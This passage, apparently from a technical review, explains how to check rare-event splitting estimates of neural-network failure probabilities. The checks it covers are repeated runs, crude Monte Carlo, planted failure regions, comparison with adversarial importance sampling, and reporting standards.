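Repeated runs show whether the scatter of the estimates matches the error expected from one run. If good mixing should give a coefficient of variation of about 30%, but the logarithms of the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.9, the particles are far from independent. Ten runs determine that standard deviation only to within about 25%.

*nestcheck* (2018) makes this comparison for nested sampling and warns that errors from imperfect sampling are harder to detect in the normalising constant than in the inferred parameters, because the constant has more random error to begin with. The same problem applies to failure probabilities. An estimate far above the rest should never be discarded as an outlier, because its run may be the only one that found the main failure region.

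Agreement between runs is much weaker evidence, because every run can miss the same isolated region. If the region holds a share w of all inputs, the probability that K runs of N particles all miss it is (1 − w)^(NK). For w = 10⁻⁵, ten runs and 1,000 particles, this is 90%. If every input in the region is a failure, p is at least 10⁻⁵, yet all ten runs could return estimates near 10⁻¹⁰. The ten runs contain only 10,000 initial draws in total, so their agreement can rule out only isolated regions with a share above about 0.03%, at 95% confidence.

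*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proves a similar result for importance sampling. Suppose failure occurs when a standard Gaussian x is above 5 or below −4, and we draw samples from a Gaussian centred at 5. Nearly all of the failure probability lies below −4, but a sample lands there with probability 10⁻¹⁹. With 10,000 draws, the estimated error is about 2%, but the estimate of the failure probability is 110 times too low.

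Arief and colleagues also tested splitting on a two-dimensional problem with two failure regions and probabilities around 10⁻²⁴, where its estimates were 30–40% too low. In a 15-dimensional simulation of one car following another, splitting gave stable estimates, but two other methods gave higher ones. They take this as a sign that splitting underestimated the crash probability, though there was no exact value to confirm it.

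### Crude sampling at the lower levels

A million crude Monte Carlo draws would almost certainly reveal the isolated region in the example above, since about ten would land in it. The same draws also estimate P(h > L) to within 10% at every level L where this probability is above 10⁻⁴. If the splitting estimate disagrees with these values, its estimates at higher levels can't be trusted either.

Crude draws that score above L are exact, independent samples from the conditional distribution, so the user can also compare their features with those of the particles, which reveals more than comparing probabilities alone. In Breitung's two-piece example, the main failure region holds only 0.9% of the inputs above the 0.01 level, so a splitting run with no particles there would still get that level's probability almost right. Among a million crude draws, about 10,000 would clear the level, and about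 90 of those would be in the region the run missed.

The exact draws can also test the kernel. Applying t moves that reject at L should leave their distribution unchanged, so any clear difference points to a programming error or a broken tuning rule.

Agreement with crude sampling at a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ is weak evidence of good mixing at 10⁻¹⁰, where chains need shorter steps and the region above the level may have split into separate parts. The comparisons by Webb and colleagues have this limitation.

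### Tests with a known answer

In *A statistical test for Nested Sampling algorithms*, Buchner (2014) tests the constrained sampler separately, using functions for which the probability of exceeding each level is known. Some existing algorithms failed this test. For splitting, the obvious test function is the linear score x₁ − L in Gaussian coordinates, for which p = Φ(−L). A wrong estimate of p reveals errors in the acceptance rule or the level calculation.

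This test is easy to pass, however, because the estimate can be right while every coordinate except x₁ barely moves, and because there is only one failure region. Tit and colleagues used a linear score to check the error rates of their certification test over 1,000 runs, but they drew the new particles directly, so the experiment confirmed the statistical theory without testing the Markov chain.

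A better test plants a failure region in the real problem. Choose a random direction u of length 1 and replace the score h(x) by

max(h(x), a(u·x − 4.75)).

The second term is positive with probability 10⁻⁶. If the network's own failures have probability 10⁻¹⁰, the correct answer is almost exactly 10⁻⁶. The test takes no extra network calls per input. The slope a controls the difficulty, since a steep slope keeps the planted term far below the network's score until late in the run.

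To see the effect, let the network's score be x₁ − 6.36, take u along x₂ and set a = 10.

| Level | Probability above the level | Share in the planted region |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.09 | 0.01% |
| −4 | 0.009 | 0.07% |
| −3 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 1% |
| −2 | 9 × 10⁻⁶ | 29% |
| −1 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 98% |
| 0 | 10⁻⁶ | 99.99% |

With 1,000 particles, about 99% of runs start with no particle in the planted region, so the chains must find it later for the estimate to be correct. Runs that return 10⁻¹⁰ have missed it. Repeating the test with several slopes and directions shows how hard a region can be to find before the sampler fails. Real failures may still be harder to reach than planted ones, for example if they lie in narrow, curved regions.

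### Comparison with an independent method

A second method is most useful as a check on splitting when it fails for different reasons. The 2024 importance sampler of Tit and Furon starts from adversarial attacks, so it doesn't depend on chains reaching failures from typical inputs. Either method can miss failures, the sampler because the attack doesn't find them and splitting because the chains don't reach them, and this usually makes the estimate too low. If the two estimates differ by much more than their random errors, the lower one is more likely to have missed failures.

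An attack can expose a problem without a full second estimate. Suppose it finds a failure at distance 5 from the origin in Gaussian coordinates. If the decision boundary is nearly flat there, that region alone has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁷. If splitting gives an estimate of 10⁻¹², either the failures near that point fill a very narrow pocket or the chains missed them. Sampling around the point can show which is true. Thales Group's software package *Statistical Reliability ML* combines such attacks with crude sampling, importance sampling and a first-order reliability method.

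Tit and Furon's method cannot handle inputs as large as ImageNet's, so it cannot be used to check the ImageNet certifications of Tit and colleagues. The upper bounds of Arief and colleagues would be an alternative only if making a failing input more extreme in every coordinate always produced another failure, and there is no reason to expect this of noise around a photograph.

### What to report

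*Nested sampling methods* complains that papers often omit the proposal, its adaptation or the number of steps, which severely limits the value of numerical comparisons. A splitting estimate for a neural network should come with at least:

- the kernel, and the coordinates in which it moves;
- the rule that sets the step size, and when it changes;
- the number of moves t per refresh;
- the number of particles N;
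- the acceptance rate at each level;
- the number of distinct ancestors at each level;
- the estimates with t and 2t moves, with their random errors;
- the number of independent runs and all of their estimates, including zeros.
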